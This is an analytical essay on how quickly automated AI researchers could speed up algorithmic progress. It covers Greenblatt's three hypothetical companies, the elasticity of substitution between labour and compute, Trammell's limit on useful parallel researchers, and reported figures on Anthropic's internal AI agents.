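AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 10 million H100s and one calendar year to do research. Its 200,000 AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so the year is like 50 years to them and the chips seem 50 times slower.

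Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is similar to NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so he argues that AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. His best guess is about 20 times. If AI sped up algorithmic research by more than 20 times, he would expect at least three years of ordinary AI progress within a year.

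The headcounts allow for diminishing returns to extra staff. NormalCorp has 5 times as many staff as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp. If λ, the exponent on headcount, is 0.7 for the first increase and 0.3 for the second, the two increases have about the same effect, since 5^0.7 is about 3.1 and 50^0.3 is about 3.2.

To argue that speeding researchers up should help as much as slowing them down hurts, Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and have built an AI industry with as many chips as ours. They could make the same comparison, and for them the step up to AutomatedCorp would be much like the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp for us. Anyone who thinks that labour stops helping just above the human level needs to explain why the aliens would be wrong to think it stops helping just above their own.

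One commenter objected that AI companies have adapted their methods to the current ratio of labour to chips. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and couldn't finish an ordinary large training run in its week. A company that had always worked under such constraints would do better than SlowCorp, because it would have developed shorter training runs and automated much more of the routine tuning. The commenter conceded that AutomatedCorp would have plenty of labour to adapt its own methods. Even so, part of the tenfold loss would come from the sudden change, and reversing the step wouldn't recover all of it. This weakens the case for a 20-fold speedup, though the commenter couldn't say by how much.

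### How much of AutomatedCorp's advantage is speed?

AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its 10 million chips to run researchers, at ten chips per researcher. Greenblatt and Lifland note that if copies and speed trade one for one, the same chips could run 10 million researchers at human speed. The table compares these choices and includes Steinhardt's less favorable exchange rate. At that rate, a copy running 50 times as fast takes the chips of about 350 ordinary copies, so the chips would run only 28,000 fast researchers.

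| Use of the same chips | Labour effort compared with NormalCorp, if λ is 0.3 | If λ is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million copies at human speed | 10 times | 240 times |
| 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed | 160 times | 770 times |
| 28,000 copies at 50 times human speed | 90 times | 200 times |

If λ is 0.3, nearly all of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed, and it would be worth giving up many copies to get it. If λ is 0.7 and speed reduces the number of copies as much as Steinhardt's rate implies, the company would do better with 10 million slow copies. At that rate, speed is the better choice only when λ is below two thirds. The true threshold is likely lower, because the rate probably understates how many copies must be given up for speed with large modern models.

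Fifty times human speed may also be less extreme than it sounds. It includes a factor of three for working around the clock, so each AI researcher has to think only about 17 times as fast as a person. If human thought runs at eight tokens per second, that is about 130 tokens per second, which some models already exceed. But GPT-5 used roughly 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would on tasks lasting an hour. An AI researcher that used that many would need to generate 440 to 4,400 tokens per second, and most current hardware can't run a large model at the upper end of that range.

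### When chips for experiments run short

Automated AI researchers need chips both to think and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute for the final training of released models and the rest for experiments. If extra labour is nearly useless without more experiments, a lack of compute will limit the feedback loop.

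Greenblatt and Lifland compare AI research to growing wheat. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water grows much less wheat, but one with a hundred times the usual water grows hardly any more, because land becomes the limit. If AI companies already balance spending on staff and chips, slowing their researchers down might slow AI progress far more than speeding them up would speed it up.

Greenblatt doubts that labour and chips work well together only in a narrow range of proportions. The computing used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and 2025. Companies found good uses for chips throughout, which would be surprising if the range were narrow.

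A commenter replied that total computing power might be the wrong measure, because researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the leading models. The number of such experiments has grown much less than computing power, since the models have grown too. The commenter doubted that any number of experiments on GPT-2-sized models could have led to tool use or reasoning models. Another commenter added that many methods improve small models but not large ones, so companies test new ideas close to full size before relying on them.

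Greenblatt answered that a laboratory unable to run enough large experiments could aim for a smaller model. Training with about 10²⁵ operations might use 1,000 times less computing, a loss he equates to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If its researchers could work many times faster at the smaller size, they would soon make that up. He also pointed out that researchers still use older inventions such as the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. Lessons from small models apparently lose some but not all of their value at larger sizes, so a shortage of large experiments probably does slow research, but less than the strictest version of the argument suggests.

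Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company responds by using about σ% more computing per researcher. A common formula is

effort = (*a* × labour^ρ + (1 − *a*) × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The number *a* is labour's initial share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. In the next table, *a* is set to that share, and a company has 160 times its present labour effort, as in AutomatedCorp with λ at 0.3, but the same number of chips.

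| σ | Pace of research with 160 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (labour can't replace computing at all) | 1 time | 1 time |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 3 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 5.4 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 31 times | No limit |

When σ is below 1, research has a maximum pace that neither more copies nor faster ones can exceed. The feedback loop would then boost research once and fade, unless the AIs found ways to learn more from each experiment.

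Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in 2025, using data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had bought much more of it per researcher, so Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour and computing easy to substitute for each other. When they instead counted experiments at the size of leading models, they got −0.10. σ cannot be negative, but this estimate was within the margin of error of zero.

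Those results fall at opposite ends of the table, so they span almost every possible outcome. The data were also poor. Whitfill and Wu had to assume, from one report about OpenAI, that every company's research computing was the same multiple of its training computing in every year. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

More recent guesses disagree too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* cites Anthropic's estimate that doubling its overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. With the fourfold gain in the title, employees would have to be about 40 times as productive. The post estimates that speeding up their work about fivefold would be enough, and interprets another forecasting group's model as implying about eightfold. If the pace of progress rises as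 a power of labour, the exponent is 0.19 for Anthropic's figure, 0.43 for the post's and 0.33 for the other group's. With 160 times the labour, progress would be 2.6 times as fast using Anthropic's exponent and nearly 9 times as fast using the post's.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once would apply even if chips were plentiful. Twice as many factory workers can make twice as many cars by repeating the same work, but making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing. More researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

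In Trammell's model, useful research effort is either the effort available or the amount that current methods can use, whichever is smaller. He calls these methods "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's tools for running teams of agents as an example.

The ceiling has two sources. Experiments have serial depth, meaning some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only something like faster chips can shorten each one. Researchers must also coordinate by planning work that doesn't overlap, learning from one another's results and deciding which directions deserve more people.

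A laboratory can't avoid both problems by trying everything at once. Trammell calculates that a model with 10 trillion weights of one bit each has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Storing them all would take a structure far too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

Better technology can raise the ceiling, so what happens to the loop depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, they cause the same explosion as in the standard model. If it rises more slowly, there may still be an explosion, but a slower one. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may permanently speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

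The earlier example, with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.3, can illustrate this. The percentages are only for that example.

| Rise in the ceiling each time *A* doubles | Effect on the next doubling of *A* |
|---|---|
| 100% or more | Takes 13% less time |
| 74% | Takes 7% less time |
| 52% | Takes the same time |
| Less than 52% | Takes longer |

Trammell thinks a lack of researchers usually held technology back in the past, so history offers little evidence about the ceiling. The ceiling could matter a great deal once a laboratory can add a million researchers in a day. He thinks hardly anyone has studied how quickly the ceiling might rise, so nobody can yet say which row is closest to reality.

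A laboratory that makes its 1,000 AI researchers ten times as fast avoids part of the problem with adding copies, because it doesn't have to divide the work more finely or keep more researchers informed. But their experiments still include steps that must run one after another, so the researchers would spend more of their time waiting unless the chips got faster too.

### What still helps when experiments are scarce

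Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 1,000 experiments a year. Extra copies can design each experiment more carefully, check the results for mistakes, and look for ways to make experiments use less compute. But after a hundred copies have reviewed a plan, the next hundred probably won't find much wrong with it.

Fast copies can learn more from the same number of experiments by running them in sequence. If each experiment could use all the chips, each would take less than nine hours. People who need a week to study a result and plan the next test would have to plan about 19 experiments at a time, without knowing how the others in the batch turned out. An AI that needed only a few minutes could learn from every result before choosing the next experiment. How much this helps depends on how well a single experiment can be spread across all the chips.

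Better judgement, which researchers call research taste, seems likely to help most. If 2% of a researcher's ideas work, 1,000 experiments give 20 improvements. A researcher whose ideas work 10% of the time gets 100 from the same chips. Chips for experiments are scarce, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable, which more copies or more speed don't do directly.

There is some evidence that AI's research taste is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of its models' decisions with those of human researchers at points in real AI research. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. These are the company's own results, and choosing a good next step is easier than choosing a good direction for a year of research.

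A commenter on the three-company post thought that researchers acquire taste mostly by running experiments, which would make taste hard to develop when experiments are scarce. Copying could help because a laboratory could train one model on the results of every experiment it has ever run and give the improved weights to every copy, whereas a human researcher learns mainly from her own few hundred experiments.

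Cunningham and colleagues also discuss how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Older research on the trade-off between training and running costs implies that one extra point is worth about 15% to 30% more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. By this measure, one copy of the newer model is worth between 11 and 120 copies of the older one. This wide range comes from combining two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

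Even an AI with good judgement can run out of useful things to improve. Suppose training has two parts, each responsible for half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Eliminating the computing for that part would double overall efficiency, and then progress from this source would stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect short spurts of growth like this, because AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check. For example, a program that runs at 50% of a chip's capacity is easy to test, but nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

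### What laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures so far. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

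The overall pace has risen much less. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report says that AI has made the company's research significantly faster, but the company believes the pace has not yet doubled.

These reports are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose a company with 3,000 researchers adds 30,000 agents, each as good as a person (surely an overestimate), giving it 11 times as many researchers. Suppose also that labour is a third of research spending and σ is 1. If λ is 0.3, labour effort roughly doubles and research becomes only 1.3 times as fast. If λ is 0.7, research becomes 1.75 times as fast. So a less than twofold speedup doesn't show that the agents are poor researchers, since excellent ones might produce much the same result.

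Code output is an even worse guide to the pace of research. According to Benzinga, the August risk report says that Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production software. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's figure that daily lines merged per engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But people still had to review the code, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, that review had become the new bottleneck, an example of Amdahl's law.

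### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the loop would have to be for progress to accelerate without more chips or people. Three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is the ratio λ/β from the growth equation
- the proportional rise in research effort from each extra point on the capabilities index
- the number of points gained from each unit of growth in log *A*, with natural logarithms

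They put the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. The third is about 6.5, so the second must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point.

They compare this with Anthropic's recent experience. Engineers seemed to gain little from AI in early 2025, but in a later survey they reported being about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. The strength of the whole loop is then about 0.56, well below the threshold of 1. To reach that threshold over the same 16 points, the engineers would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive.

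The true figure for that period may be lower still. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and the gain applies only to human work. If labour is a third of research effort, making labour four times as productive raises total effort by about 60%, or roughly 3% per point.

Other assumptions would put the gain above the threshold. Nine per cent is an average, and AI became much more useful towards the end of the period. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would amount to 17% per point. Cunningham and colleagues also cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of development, improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples each year, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% average.

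A separate calculation suggests that the loop depends heavily on the share of its research budget that a laboratory spends on running AI researchers. If each extra point on the index is worth 30% more copies, that share must be about half for the loop to reach the threshold. If a point is worth only 15% more copies, the loop would fall just short even if the whole budget went to running them. AI companies don't publish this share, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding with AI had risen 100-fold in six months.

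Progress can also speed up while the loop is below the threshold, because the threshold assumes that chips and staff stay fixed. But the world's supply of AI computing has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better models bring in money to buy more of it. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic feedback to act more slowly than better algorithms, since somebody has to build the chips and data centres first.
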